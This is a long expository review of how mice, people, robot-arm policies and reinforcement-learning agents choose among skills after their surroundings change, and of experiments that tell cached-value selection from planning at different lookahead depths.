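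With the obstacle gone, the mice could run straight to the shelter, but in 42% of 26 escapes on the left side they headed for where the obstacle's edge had been. Mice that had explored a platform without an obstacle ran straight to the shelter. An earlier study by Shamash and colleagues (2021) found that mice remember such an edge as a location on the platform, not as a particular turn of the body. The running itself therefore still worked, but the choice of where to run first was out of date, so the failure was in the selector.

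The choice depended on practice at running to the edge. In another group, a two-second light pulse to the premotor cortex, a brain region that helps to control movement, stopped each mouse whenever it ran towards the left edge while exploring. These mice still saw the edge and spent as much time near it as the others, but after the obstacle had gone, they aimed for it in only 13% of 23 escapes. Mice that completed two such runs before the interruptions began later aimed for the edge in 65% of escapes, so the pulses had not simply made the edge unpleasant. Stopping mice on the way from the edge to the shelter made no clear difference, as these mice aimed for the edge in 55% of escapes.

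The mice may have been planning with an out-of-date map rather than choosing from cached values. In simulations by Shamash and colleagues, three kinds of agent kept going round the missing obstacle: one with cached values, one that stored which places tend to follow each action, and a planner that revised its map only gradually. A planner that revised its map at once ran straight to the shelter on 94% of runs. Persisting with the old route therefore shows that something the animal stored is out of date, but not whether it was planning.

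In another condition of the 2021 study, mice explored with an obstacle but no shelter, and later ran straight to the shelter when one was available. The simulated agent with cached values found no route, while the one that stored which places follow each action always went by way of the edge. None of the simple agents matched the mice in both conditions, but a combined agent did. It used a cached value when it had a good one and otherwise switched to a fast planner.

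Mice might also follow the old route without any stale knowledge. From the back of the platform, the route past the obstacle's old edge is nearly as short as the straight line, and a planner might reasonably keep a familiar route that is only slightly longer. Mice that heard the sound while standing close to the obstacle's former position, where the detour would have been much longer, ran directly to the shelter. A longer obstacle would lengthen the old route and so give a clearer result.

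Mice can learn where paths lead. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, twelve mice spent about ten minutes exploring an arena where the direct, central path to the shelter was a dead end. They fled along one of the two side paths in 82% of 61 trials. Eight other mice, whose central path was open, fled along that path in 60% of 47 trials. But each group had learned only its own arena, so the experiment shows how mice learn a layout, not how they respond when it changes.

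### Robot arms and moved objects

Robot researchers now run many tests of this sort, mostly on vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Many of these models have no separate selector. The instruction determines the task, and the network produces the movements. One can still ask whether a robot failed because it did the wrong task or because it did the right task badly.

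The usual benchmark is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated household tasks with 50 human demonstrations of each. Leading models succeed on well over 90% of its standard tests. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the scenes. When objects swapped places, two well-known models, OpenVLA and π0, failed completely. A stronger model, π0.5, had a 38% success rate on its best group of tasks.

The arm often moved to where the object had stood in the demonstrations. When the experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for its usual spot and closed on nothing. Here the robot was attempting the right task with outdated movements, so the failure is in the skill internals. Strictly speaking, moving a bottle changes the robot's starting state but not the effects of its actions. For a policy that has memorised a path, though, it has the same result as changing those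 effects, because a reach that used to end at the bottle no longer does.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found the same weakness by separating two kinds of change. Adding distracting objects hardly affected five of the ten models they tested, but moving the target hurt those five much more. With both kinds of change together, π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 70.4%, and that of another model, UniVLA, fell from 95.2% to 34.3%. Starting the arm in a different pose reduced π0's success rate to 6.6%.

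Other failures concern selection. Fei and colleagues kept the scene and changed the instruction, for example from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task. On one group of tasks, one model did about as well without an instruction as with one. It had apparently learned to choose the task based on the scene alone, which is a very simple form of reactive selection.

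A scoring problem can look like this failure. Singh and Kanjilal (2026) point out in *RageVLA* that LIBERO-PRO's software takes the instruction from a file name, which stays the same when the task changes. Some robots may therefore have been given the old instruction and followed it, while the software checked for the new goal. In an independent run of π0.5, supplying the new instruction raised success on changed tasks from 4% to 26%. The near-zero scores on the public leaderboard are thus poor evidence about selection, although many failures remain unexplained even with the new instruction.

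Failures on sequences of tasks are harder to diagnose. Zhou and colleagues describe a robot that could put a bowl on a stove or turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction asked for both. They concluded that it did not understand how the two tasks fit together. The robot may also have failed because the first task left the arm and the bowl in unfamiliar positions, since these models are very sensitive to where they start. An experimenter could place the bowl on the stove, leave the arm where the first task would have left it, and ask only for the stove to be turned on. If the robot fails, the skill is at fault, and if it succeeds, the problem is more likely to be in moving from one skill to the next.

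Giving a system the correct subgoals also helps to locate a failure. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) reports that, on sixteen robot tasks that require memory, a system called GroundSG succeeded 84% of the time when it received the correct subgoals, but 12% when a general-purpose model, Gemini, chose them. Most of the failures with Gemini came from its choice of subgoals. Inserting a peg was an exception. Even with correct subgoals, the robot succeeded only 16% of the time, compared with 98% for people, so the problem was its movements.

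Better training can repair the skills. Singh and Kanjilal trained a small policy on demonstrations that they had rearranged at random, and gave it an explicit list of objects and their positions. When they moved the target 28 cm along one axis of the table, the policy succeeded in 86.5% of runs, compared with 10.5% for π0.5. When they shuffled the positions in the list without changing the objects or camera images, its success rate fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, even in the original layout, where a memorised path would have worked. The policy's movements must therefore depend on the positions it is given.

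That still isn't evidence of planning inside the skill, because the network turns positions directly into movements without comparing the consequences of alternatives. The network is a cached closed-loop skill with good information. Better movement also didn't always come with success on new tasks. On one group of changed tasks, the policy completed only 20% when it had the new instruction, about the same as π0.5.

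ASPIRE, a system that Singh and Kanjilal discuss for comparison, succeeds almost every time, both when objects are moved and when the task is changed. A large language model writes a program for each task, using tools for perception and motion planning, and debugs it on practice layouts. In one comparison, the two most successful models needed roughly an hour and $12 to $18 per task. When the finished program runs, its motion planner can adapt each reach to the objects present. But the code may already fix the order of the skills, so a high score would not show that the upper level is still planning.

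## How many skills ahead the agent looks

In the apple test, a planner that looked one skill ahead walked to the wrong room, while one that looked two skills ahead went straight to the right one. So a selector's lookahead depth affects which tests it passes. An experimenter can measure this depth with a longer chain of choices, but several other processes can be mistaken for a deep search or can hide one.

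### Counting skills instead of steps

If every skill lasts ten steps, a selector that looks two skills ahead predicts twenty steps but considers only two decisions. With four skills to choose from at each decision, it compares 4², or 16, sequences. An agent that planned the same twenty steps one at a time, with four possible moves at each, would have to compare 4²⁰ sequences, which is more than a trillion.

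The selector can foresee events twenty steps away, but it can't work out a plan that needs three good decisions in a row unless its cached values already take the third into account. Counting steps therefore makes it look like a deeper planner than it is. Counting skills shows how many decisions the agent can coordinate, which distinguishes a shallow selector from a deep one.

### When cached values outweigh the search

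A selector that looks n skills ahead adds up the rewards it expects during those skills and then adds a leaf value. If every skill lasts k steps, the sum for one sequence is

Q = r₁ + γᵏ r₂ + γ²ᵏ r₃ + … + γⁿᵏ V(leaf)

Here r₁ is the reward from the first skill, r₂ the reward from the second, and so on. The factor γⁿᵏ is the weight of the leaf value. With γ at 0.95 and ten-step skills, the weight is 0.60 after one skill, 0.36 after two and 0.21 after three. With γ at 0.99, the weight is still 0.74 after three skills.

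A stale leaf value can therefore decide the outcome of a real search. Suppose that γ is 0.95 and each skill lasts ten steps, so a leaf value one skill ahead is multiplied by about 0.60. Going north collects 5 and leads to a state worth 4. Going south collects 2 and leads to a state that was once worth 12 but is now worth 4. A selector that looks one skill ahead computes 5 + 0.60 × 4 = 7.4 for north. For south it uses the old leaf value and computes 2 + 0.60 × 12 = 9.2, so it goes south, although the correct figure is 4.4. The selector predicted the results of both skills accurately but still made the same choice as a habitual selector. If the same error of 8 had come after three skills instead of one, it would have added only 1.7 to the total, too little to overcome north's true lead of 3.

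When rewards come only at the end of a task, as in the two rooms, a shallow planner's first choice depends entirely on its leaf values.

### A chain of four choices

In one example, a path passes four junctions and ends at a jar of honey. At each junction, the agent chooses between a skill that continues along the path and a skill that takes a side path. The side paths lead to foods worth 9, 8, 7 and 6, in that order, and the honey is worth 10. Steps have no penalty, and γ is 1. The agent has trained from every junction, and its stored value for each is 10, because continuing to the honey is always best.

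The experimenter now makes honey worthless, somewhere away from the path, and tests the agent before it can update anything except honey's value. The best choice is to leave at whichever junction the agent has reached. A planner can find this choice only if its search reaches the honey, because only then does it look up the honey's current value.

At junction 3, a selector with a lookahead depth of two works out that walking on leads to junction 4, where the best remaining choice is the side path worth 6. The side path at junction 3 is worth 7, so the selector takes it. At junction 2, two more walks would take the selector only as far as junction 4, where it looks up the old value of 10. That is more than the 8 it would get from the side path at junction 2, so it walks on.

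| Lookahead depth | Junction 1 | Junction 2 | Junction 3 | Junction 4 | Earned on a trip from junction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reactive, cached values) | walks on | walks on | walks on | walks on | 0 |
| 1 | walks on | walks on | walks on | leaves | 6 |
| 2 | walks on | walks on | leaves | leaves | 7 |
| 3 | walks on | leaves | leaves | leaves | 8 |
| 4 | leaves | leaves | leaves | leaves | 9 |

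A planner of depth k with stale leaf values changes only its last k choices. One trip from junction 1 is enough to measure the depth, because a deeper planner leaves the chain earlier. Starting the agent at each junction in turn also tests whether the depth is fixed. If it is, the changed choices should form an unbroken run at the end of the chain. An agent that leaves at junctions 2 and 4 but walks on at junction 3 is not searching to a fixed depth.

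The same chain can show whether the agent's limit is a number of skills or a length of time. Suppose an agent changes all four choices when each skill lasts ten steps. The experimenter then retrains it with skills that last twenty steps. If it still changes all four, it can plan at least four skills ahead at both lengths. If it changes only the last two, its limit is probably about forty steps.

The values in this example suit an agent that does not discount. With γ at 0.95 and ten-step skills, the honey would be worth less than 1.5 from junction 1, and the agent would have taken the side path there throughout its training. The experimenter would need to make the side paths near the start much less attractive.

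### What can spoil the count

A successor-feature selector appears to have a depth of four in this test because it leaves as soon as honey is worthless. Reversing the test distinguishes it from a planner of that depth, as raising the worth of the dates did. In the reversed test, honey is worthless during training, so the agent learns to leave at every junction. The honey's worth then rises to 10. A planner of depth k again changes its last k choices. The successor-feature selector changes only its choice at junction 4, because at the earlier junctions its stored features for walking on contain the food from the next side path.

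An agent also seems to plan further ahead than it does if it updates its leaf values during the test. Suppose a planner of depth one stores each value it computes. On its first trip after the honey loses its worth, it leaves at junction 4 and lowers that junction's stored value to 6. On the second trip, it looks up that 6 when it reaches junction 3 and leaves there, and by the fourth trip it leaves at junction 1. Averaging over many trips would therefore greatly overestimate the planner's depth. Only the first trip measures its depth correctly, unless the experimenter can stop the agent from updating its values.

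Background replay can do the same before the first trip, as it could in the apple test, and then even a reactive selector leaves at junction 1. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can prevent this by switching off replay between revaluation and test.

Pruning has the opposite effect. A planner that prunes drops some sequences without working them out, and it may drop the one that matters. In the original test, the honey lies on the path the agent usually takes, which most searches would include. In the reversed test, it lies on a path the agent has been avoiding, so a pruning planner may miss it and look as if it stores successor features. More time or more candidate sequences should help a planner that prunes, but not a selector that only looks up stored features.

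A planner's success can depend heavily on which candidate sequences it evaluates. The system that Farebrother and colleagues built evaluates only a sample of the possible sequences. With one library of policies, it reached the goal in the largest maze 79% of the time when it sampled routes that headed for the goal, but 35% when it sampled from general behaviour. With four cubes to move, goal-directed sampling did worse, succeeding 9% of the time compared with 67% for general sampling. A planner that fails after a change may therefore have looked far enough ahead but sampled the wrong sequences.

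### People under time pressure

In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) tested whether people use "plan-until-habit", a strategy that combines a short search with cached values. This is the same calculation as a search with a leaf value.

The task had three stages. A person chose between two abstract images, and each choice led to one second-stage state 70% of the time and to another 30% of the time. There the person chose between two more images, each of which usually led to one of four final states and rarely to another. Only one final state contained a reward at any time. The reward stayed there for about five trials and then moved to another at random, so people had to keep changing which state they aimed for.

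Three depths were possible at the first choice. A person who looked two choices ahead could aim for the final state where the reward had just been. A person who looked one choice ahead would aim for the second-stage state that had come before the reward, relying on its stored value. A person with no lookahead would simply repeat a first choice that had paid off. Each predicts a different pattern after a rewarded trial:

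| Transitions on the rewarded trial | Depth 2 | Depth 1 | Depth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| common, then common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| common, then rare | switch | repeat | repeat |
| rare, then common | switch | switch | repeat |
| rare, then rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

Fifteen people had 2 seconds to respond at each stage, and another fifteen had 700 milliseconds. Both groups showed clear signs of looking two choices ahead, but these signs were stronger in the group with more time, after rewarded trials (p = 0.011) and unrewarded ones (p = 0.027). Signs of looking only one choice ahead were stronger under time pressure after rewarded trials (p = 0.034), but not after unrewarded ones (p = 0.9).

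Keramati and colleagues also fitted models that mixed the three depths in every possible combination. In both groups, the best model for the first choice mixed depths one and two and left out pure habit. The weight on depth one was higher in the hurried group (p < 0.01). At the second stage, where only one more choice remained, people mixed planning with pure habit. The average weight on habit was 0.37 in the slower group and 0.59 in the hurried one. People who relied more on depth one at the first stage also tended to rely more on habit at the second.

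This is good evidence that people sometimes stop a search early and use a stored value. The result can't be explained by people attaching value to the goal they had been aiming at, as in the experiments on habitual goal selection, because they would then repeat the first choice after every reward. The effect of time pressure is a little less certain, because the groups were small and the hurried group had more practice (500 trials against 350). A fitted weight of one half could mean that a person looked one choice ahead on half the trials or that every decision blended two estimates, so the weights can't be read as depths. Each choice was a single key press, so the task measures depth in choices but doesn't test skills that last several steps.

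The results also count against a simpler form of pruning, suggested by Huys and colleagues (2012, 2015), in which people cut off parts of the decision tree without putting a cached value in their place. This task gives no reward until the last stage, so a person who stopped after one choice and counted nothing beyond it would value both options at zero and have no preference. People did have preferences, and these followed the pattern expected if they were using cached values.

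*Interplay of approximate planning strategies* (Huys et al., 2015) is about how people break long problems into fragments. This complicates the chain test, because how far a person looks ahead then depends on where they are. Suppose someone plans junctions 1 to 3 as one problem and treats junction 4 as another. At junction 1 they work out three skills, stop at junction 4 and look up its old value of 10, so they walk on. They do the same at junctions 2 and 3, and leave only at junction 4. The test gives a depth of one, although the person looked three skills ahead at the start. Adding a junction near the beginning of the path could reveal the mistake if it shifts the fragments, because the person would then leave at a different point even though the last four choices are the same.

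### A change that the agent sees only up close

In machine learning, *The LoCA Regret* (Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar test, called local change adaptation, for agents that learn a model. The task can end in either of two places, on opposite sides of the world. During training, the first gives a reward of 4 and the second a reward of 2, so from most starting points the agent should head for the first. The reward at the first place then drops to 1, and the agent experiences the drop only while confined to a small zone around that place. Finally, the experimenter starts the agent midway between the two places and watches where it goes.

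An ideal planner heads for the second ending immediately, without having visited the middle since the change. Van Seijen and colleagues measured how much extra training an agent needed to do so. They multiplied the number of training steps between checks by the share of test runs that failed to reach the second ending in time, and called the total the regret. In a small grid, a planner that recomputed all its values at every step had a regret of zero, even when it learned its model ten times more slowly. Sarsa(λ), a standard method that uses cached values, had a regret of 14,920 steps.

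They then tested MuZero, a 2019 system that searched with a learned model and had achieved record scores on Atari games. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. MuZero's best regret was 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa(λ), an agent with cached values. MuZero adapted much better than Sarsa(λ), but not as well as an ideal planner.

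One explanation is that MuZero had to rely on the stored values at the leaves of its search. The endings were 80 to 120 steps away, and MuZero ran 50 simulations before each move. Each simulation adds at most one new state to the search, so the search could not reach either ending. Doubling the simulations to 100 made little difference, which is unsurprising because even 100 could reach the nearest endings only by following almost a single line of moves.

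### Three planners, one of which adapted

In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test by checking only whether an agent came close to the best possible performance after the change, given enough training near the first ending. They compared three simple planners in a grid where a quarter of moves went in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one adapted to the change.

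The successful planner had a model of single steps and, after each step, recomputed the stored value of a randomly chosen state. The second planner had the same kind of model but recomputed only the value of its current state. While it was confined to the zone around the first ending, it corrected only the values there, so it still relied on old values when it started elsewhere.

A selector with perfect skill models can fail in the same way if it updates only the value of its current state. The effect of a change then spreads back one skill per visit, as it did when the one-skill planner took four trips to reach the right choice at junction 1. Ten-step skills do help, because a forty-step path needs four updates instead of forty. But if the agent never visits the earlier junctions, their values stay wrong. To avoid this, the selector can recompute values at many states where skills begin,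 or search far enough ahead to reach the change.

The third planner also updated random states, but its model predicted two steps ahead from the first action alone, so each prediction included the agent's usual second action. During training, that action led towards the first ending, and the model kept predicting movement towards that ending outside the zone after the change. It could not represent the agent taking a familiar first action and then turning the other way.

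Van Seijen and colleagues had found that this problem grows with the length of the prediction. Longer predictions helped their agents learn a new task from scratch but made them much slower to adapt:

| Length of each prediction | Regret when learning from scratch | Regret after training and a local change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 steps | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 steps | 34,510 | 34,770 |

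A skill model also predicts many steps ahead, but it doesn't have the same weakness. It predicts the result of following a particular skill, whose rule for acting stays the same when the selector's preferences change. A walk to the next junction ends there whether or not the agent still wants honey. The problem returns if the prediction continues past the end of the skill into whatever the selector usually does next, as successor features do. A skill model should therefore predict only to the end of the skill, leaving the selector to consider every possible next choice.

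These results also show that local change adaptation does not measure lookahead depth. When choosing an action, both the successful planner and the one that updated only its current state looked one step ahead. The successful one adapted because it had updated its leaf values in the background. An agent can pass this test with shallow search and up-to-date values, or even with no search when it acts.

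A planner that fails may do worse than an agent without a model. After the change, Sarsa(λ) still went to the first ending and collected a reward of 1. The two failing planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, so a low score after a change is not a sign of habit.

### Newer agents and their memories

Wan and colleagues then tested two neural-network agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated arm with two targets, and neither adapted. PlaNet searches when it has to choose an action, while DreamerV2 uses its model in the background to train a policy that it then follows.

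The fault was in the agents' models, which both agents trained on a large store of past experience. The store still held many visits to the first target from when its reward was 4, so DreamerV2 kept predicting too high a reward there. When the researchers emptied the store and refilled it with random behaviour from the changed task, DreamerV2 learned the new reward but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Deeper search would not have helped in either case, because the model would have supplied wrong rewards at every depth. Before using a chain test to measure depth, an experimenter should therefore check the agent's predictions for each skill and outcome.

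*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) solved this problem with a small change to the memory. When the agent stores a new experience and already has plenty from similar states, it deletes the oldest of those. Old rewards near the first target soon disappear from the memory, while experiences from other places remain. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all adapted. In Mountain Car, the Dyna agent needed about 30,000 stored experiences to adapt, while the best version with an ordinary memory stored 4.5 million and still failed.

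In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) divided the model instead. Their agents grouped states by reward, forming three groups in every run, one for each ending and one for everywhere else. They learned a separate model, or a separate reward-predicting part of one model, for each group. After the change, an agent updated only the part that had started to make wrong predictions. Dyna, PlaNet and Dreamer agents of this kind adapted faster than those with the improved memory. The same trend held when rewards were noisy and when the ground near the first ending became slippery after the change.

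Both papers show that neural-network planners can avoid the earlier failures. They provide less evidence about long searches. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and that longer tasks would demand more of the planning method. Alver and colleagues' grouping also relies on rewards falling into a few distinct levels.

None of these agents chose among skills. To adapt the test to a hierarchical agent, the experimenter could put the edge of the closed zone where the last skill starts. The agent would then relearn the value of that skill's outcome without running any earlier skill. In the honey example, the agent would choose only at junction 4 and then be tested at junctions 1 to 3. Unlike with revaluation away from the path, a reactive selector can correct its choice at junction 4, so only the other three junctions provide evidence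 of lookahead.

### Does a longer chain of skills help?

A deep search is useful only if the skill models stay accurate across several handovers from one skill to the next. Work published by Farebrother and colleagues in February 2026 provides some of the best evidence that they can. On long maze and cube tasks, planning over sequences of policies gave a 201% relative gain over planning in primitive actions, averaged across tasks and types of policy. It also gave an 89% gain over choosing the best single policy at each step.

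Results varied widely around the averages. With one set of policies, the robot never managed to move four cubes by following the policy for the final goal, but it succeeded 76% of the time with planning. In the largest maze, planning improved the same kind of policy only from 0% to 3%, but improved another kind from 42% to 79%. Planning could combine useful behaviours, but it couldn't make up for policies that didn't get the robot far enough through the maze.

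The only comparison of sequence length is between one policy and several. For most types of policy, the planner used sequences of five in the mazes and two to five with the cubes, adding one policy for each extra cube. For the remaining type, it used sequences of 24 shorter policies in the mazes and four to seven with the cubes. The length therefore changed only when the task or the type of policy did. The 89% gain shows that looking beyond a single policy helps, but not whether three would have done as well as five. An experimenter could test this by varying the length with the same task and policies. They would also need to consider how many candidate sequences to sample, since the same number covers a smaller share of the possibilities as sequences get longer.

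Some of the benefit came from planning at the lower level. The system chooses its first primitive action along with the sequence of policies, taking both from the candidate with the best predicted result. When Farebrother and colleagues removed this step and let the first policy pick its own action, success fell sharply for some policies, in one case from 39% to zero with four cubes. Planning at every step also gave about 20% better results on average than planning every five steps, mostly because a few policies did very badly when they ran for five steps without replanning.

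The honey test would need care with this planner, which has no cached leaf value and predicts the result of following its last policy indefinitely. If one of its policies leads all the way to the honey, the planner predicts the worthless outcome from a sequence containing only that policy and leaves at junction 1. It would then appear to look four skills ahead when it had considered only one.

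## Telling a one-skill planner from a reactive selector

As long as nothing changes, a selector that looks one skill ahead makes the same choices as one that looks up cached skill values. This is true of any task, not only the two rooms.

### Why ordinary performance cannot separate them

Cached skill values settle when the corrections in their learning rule average zero. At that point

Q(s,o) = E[ r + γᵏ max Q(s′,o′) ]

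Let V(s′) stand for max Q(s′,o′), the value of the best skill available where *o* stops. The average of r is r(s,o), the reward part of the skill model. The average of γᵏ V(s′) is Σ p(s′|s,o) V(s′), because the end-state part of the model already includes the discount. So

Q(s,o) = r(s,o) + Σ p(s′|s,o) V(s′)

The right-hand side is the sum that a one-skill planner works out when it chooses. It remains to show that the planner's leaf values are the same V. The planner learned them from what followed its own best choices, so once they settle,

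V(s) = max [ r(s,o) + Σ p(s′|s,o) V(s′) ]

The best cached values satisfy this equation too, and it has only one solution. If there were two solutions whose largest difference was d, the right-hand sides could differ by at most γd, because every skill lasts at least one step. The left-hand sides equal the right-hand sides, so d would be at most γd, and must therefore be zero when γ is below 1. Without discounting, the solution is still unique if the task always ends after a limited number of skills, because the values can be worked out backwards from the end.

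The two selectors therefore give every skill the same value in every state. Small differences can remain if the agent keeps exploring at random, because the leaf values then include some bad choices, while the cached values use the maximum and leave them out. Accurate successor features and deeper searches also give the same values. High scores in training, or long after a change, are no evidence about how a selector works. The useful evidence comes right after the change, before the cache has caught up. This interval can be short, since the reactive agent in the hall needed only two trips to correct itself when the apple went bad.

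### Three tests side by side

The apple, dates and swapped-room tests all examine this interval. Each starts with a freshly trained agent, makes one change that the agent learns about away from the hall, and allows a single trip. The agents earned:

| Selector | Apple falls to 0 | Dates rise to 12 | Rooms swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive, with cached values | 0 | 10 | 8 |
| Successor features | 8 | 10 | 8 |
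| One skill of lookahead | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Two skills of lookahead | 8 | 12 | 10 |

No two rows are the same, so the three scores together identify the selector. Some tests can't separate some pairs:

| Pair | Tests that separate them |
|---|---|
| Reactive and successor features | apple |
| Reactive and one-skill lookahead | apple, swap |
| Reactive and two-skill lookahead | apple, dates, swap |
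| Successor features and one-skill lookahead | apple, swap |
| Successor features and two-skill lookahead | dates, swap |
| One-skill and two-skill lookahead | apple, dates |

The apple test and one other are enough to tell the four kinds of agent apart. The remaining test is still worth running as a check, because an unexpected result means that something went wrong or that the agent is none of the four.

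The swap is the best single test for telling a one-skill planner from a reactive selector, because the planner's first choice is to go right and the reactive selector's is to go left. In the apple test, only their second choices differ.

Average scores can mislead if agents differ from each other or change their method from trip to trip. Suppose half of a group is reactive and half looks two skills ahead. The group averages 4 in the apple test, the same as a one-skill planner. The other tests expose the difference, because the group averages 11 for the dates and 9 for the swap, while one-skill planners would earn 10 in both. Individual choices distinguish the mixed group from one-skill planners even more clearly, because nobody in the mixed group goes left and then takes the bread.

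Real agents also make random choices. If a planner goes to the right on 95% of trips after the swap and a reactive selector does so on 5%, one trip to the right favours planning by 19 to 1. Three in a row favour it by 6,859 to 1, provided the experimenter restores the agent to its trained state before each trip.

### People choosing sequences

Dezfouli and Balleine found that people in their slot-machine game sometimes joined two key presses into one sequence, but their data could not show whether people chose the sequence by planning or from a cached value. In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) modified the game to test which it was.

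In the second experiment, the left key led to a green screen and the right key to a yellow one on 80% of trials. On the other 20%, either key led to the same red screen. People then pressed a second key and won or lost up to 5 points. The points at each ending drifted over time, and on the red screen both keys gave the same amount.

The points on the red screen should not affect a planner's choice between sequences. Suppose one sequence leads to an ending worth G points 80% of the time, another leads to one worth Y 80% of the time, and both otherwise lead to the red ending, worth R. The planner values the sequences at 0.8G + 0.2R and 0.8Y + 0.2R, so R cancels when it compares them. With cached values, R does affect the choice. If someone presses left twice, reaches the red screen and wins 5 points, the stored value of "left, left" rises and the person should tend to run that sequence again.

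Morris and Cushman looked for repeated sequences using Dezfouli and Balleine's sign, which is that participants quickly repeat both key presses after a good result, even when the screen is different. They tested whether this pattern appeared after trials that had ended on red.

Three hundred people took part online. Morris and Cushman excluded 18 who had rushed the instructions and one whose session malfunctioned. They also excluded 84 who said afterwards that they had not believed either that both first keys were equally likely to lead to red or that both keys on the red screen paid the same. That left 197 participants.

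The pattern appeared after the usual transitions but not after red ones. Following a red trial, the interaction between the last reward and repeating the first key was 0.022 (p = 0.27), and the results were 41 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one (a Bayes factor of 41). A three-way interaction of 0.44 (p < 0.0001) confirmed that the pattern was stronger after usual transitions. This difference is better evidence than the missing effect alone, which could also have meant that people weren't using sequences at all. Response times showed the same pattern, although the evidence of no effect after red trials was weak, with a Bayes factor of only 2.5.

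People were more likely to repeat their first key press after a better score on the red screen (0.20, p < 0.0001), although a planner would have ignored that score. Morris and Cushman concluded that people planned when they chose whole sequences but relied partly on cached values when they chose single key presses. Of the five models they fitted, the one with this division was almost certainly the most common in the population (probability 0.999).

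They cautioned that people might choose sequences from cached values in other tasks, and that some sequences must work this way, because even pressing a button involves a series of muscle movements. In their first experiment, which used a different layout, cached values also influenced the choice of sequences in the best model, and a model with no sequences was a close second. Some people may also have thought that a key that had just led to red was more likely to do so again. A planner with that belief would take red's points into account. Excluding the people who admitted to doubts reduced this risk, but it removed 30% of those who remained after the other exclusions.

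The experiment also doesn't show what kind of planning people did. The chance of each sequence leading to each ending never changed, so people could have stored how often each sequence led to each ending and multiplied those frequencies by the current points. A successor-feature selector, which works this way, would also ignore red. To distinguish it from one-skill lookahead, experimenters would have to change where the sequences lead.

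### Choosing goals out of habit

*Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, an earlier study by the same two researchers, seems to show the opposite arrangement, with caching at the upper level and planning at the lower level. People who found a reward in an unexpected state later favoured actions that led to the goal they had been aiming at, even actions they had not just tried. Kool and colleagues report that this effect appeared in several experiments.

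The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the 2019 game, only the left key usually led to green, so people would repeat the left key whether they attached value to the green screen or to the key itself. The effect of red's points on the first key press may therefore have been habitual goal selection again. The 2019 study adds the finding that fixed sequences did not gain value in this way.

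The tasks may also have encouraged different strategies. Morris and Cushman kept every key on the same side of the screen throughout the 2019 study to encourage participants to form sequences. In the earlier study, the available actions changed from trial to trial, so a value stored for a goal would have been useful more often than one stored for any single action.

People also plan more when planning earns them more. Kool and colleagues report that multiplying the rewards by five made people plan more in a game where planning increases earnings, but not in the original two-stage game, where it doesn't. In *When models matter*, Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) found that people can learn from an environment's demands how much to plan. This could explain why people plan more in one game than another, but it does not readily explain why they plan at one level and not the other. The two studies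 by Cushman and Morris also used the same kind of reward, graded points.

The kind of goal also matters. *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning* found that people kept acting on a previous goal after the task had given them a new one. The evidence was clear for goals of avoiding punishment, but there was only a weak trend for goals of gaining reward.

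One experiment could test both accounts by giving people four first keys, two for each goal, and enough practice to form sequences. The experimenter would then record which keys they pressed after a reward in the shared rare state. Choosing the other key for the same goal would point to a cached value for the goal, while repeating only the original key would point to a cached value for the key. Repeating both presses, even after reaching a different screen, would point to a cached value for the sequence.

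### Learned responses that imitate planning

The table assumes that the agent has never encountered these changes. Suppose instead that during training each food was sometimes worth 0, its usual amount or 12, and the rooms were sometimes swapped. That makes 3⁴ × 2 = 162 situations. An agent that observed the current situation could store the best response for each one. It would score 8, 12 and 10, like a two-skill planner, without predicting anything when it chose.

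Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed that such responses can arise even when nobody tells the agent what has changed. They simulated a reduced version of the two-stage game, suited to animal experiments. Action A led to state a on 80% of trials and to state b on the rest, and action B did the reverse. One state gave a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swapped every 50 trials.

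One of their simulated agents treated the last result as a cue for the next choice. It learned four responses:

- after a reward in a, choose A;
- after a reward in b, choose B;
- after no reward in a, choose B;
- after no reward in b, choose A.

Suppose the agent chooses A, lands in b by chance and receives a reward. An agent using ordinary cached values would tend to choose A again, but this one switches to B, as a planner would. It switches because B has been the better choice after a reward in b over many trials, not because it has predicted where B leads. The four responses stay right when the odds change, so they never need correcting.

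A more sophisticated agent continually estimated which state was the good one. If it began undecided and received a reward in a, the probability that a was the good state rose to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. Allowing for a 2% chance that the odds had just changed reduced this to about 79%. A second reward in a raised it to about 94%. The agent then gave its learned response to whichever state seemed better.

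This agent earned about as much as a planner, and both earned more than agents with ordinary cached values. With the best settings, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and a simple cached-value agent on 59.4%. So a well-trained animal has a reason to learn such responses.

Only the last trial affects the agent with four responses, so checking whether earlier trials also influence choices can tell it from a planner. The agent that estimates the good state is harder to tell apart. Akam and colleagues did so by fitting models to sessions of 10,000 trials, but they warned that this would be harder with real data, which are scarcer and may come from a mixture of strategies. They thought most human results were safe from this confusion, because people usually do only about 200 trials and learn the rules in advance.

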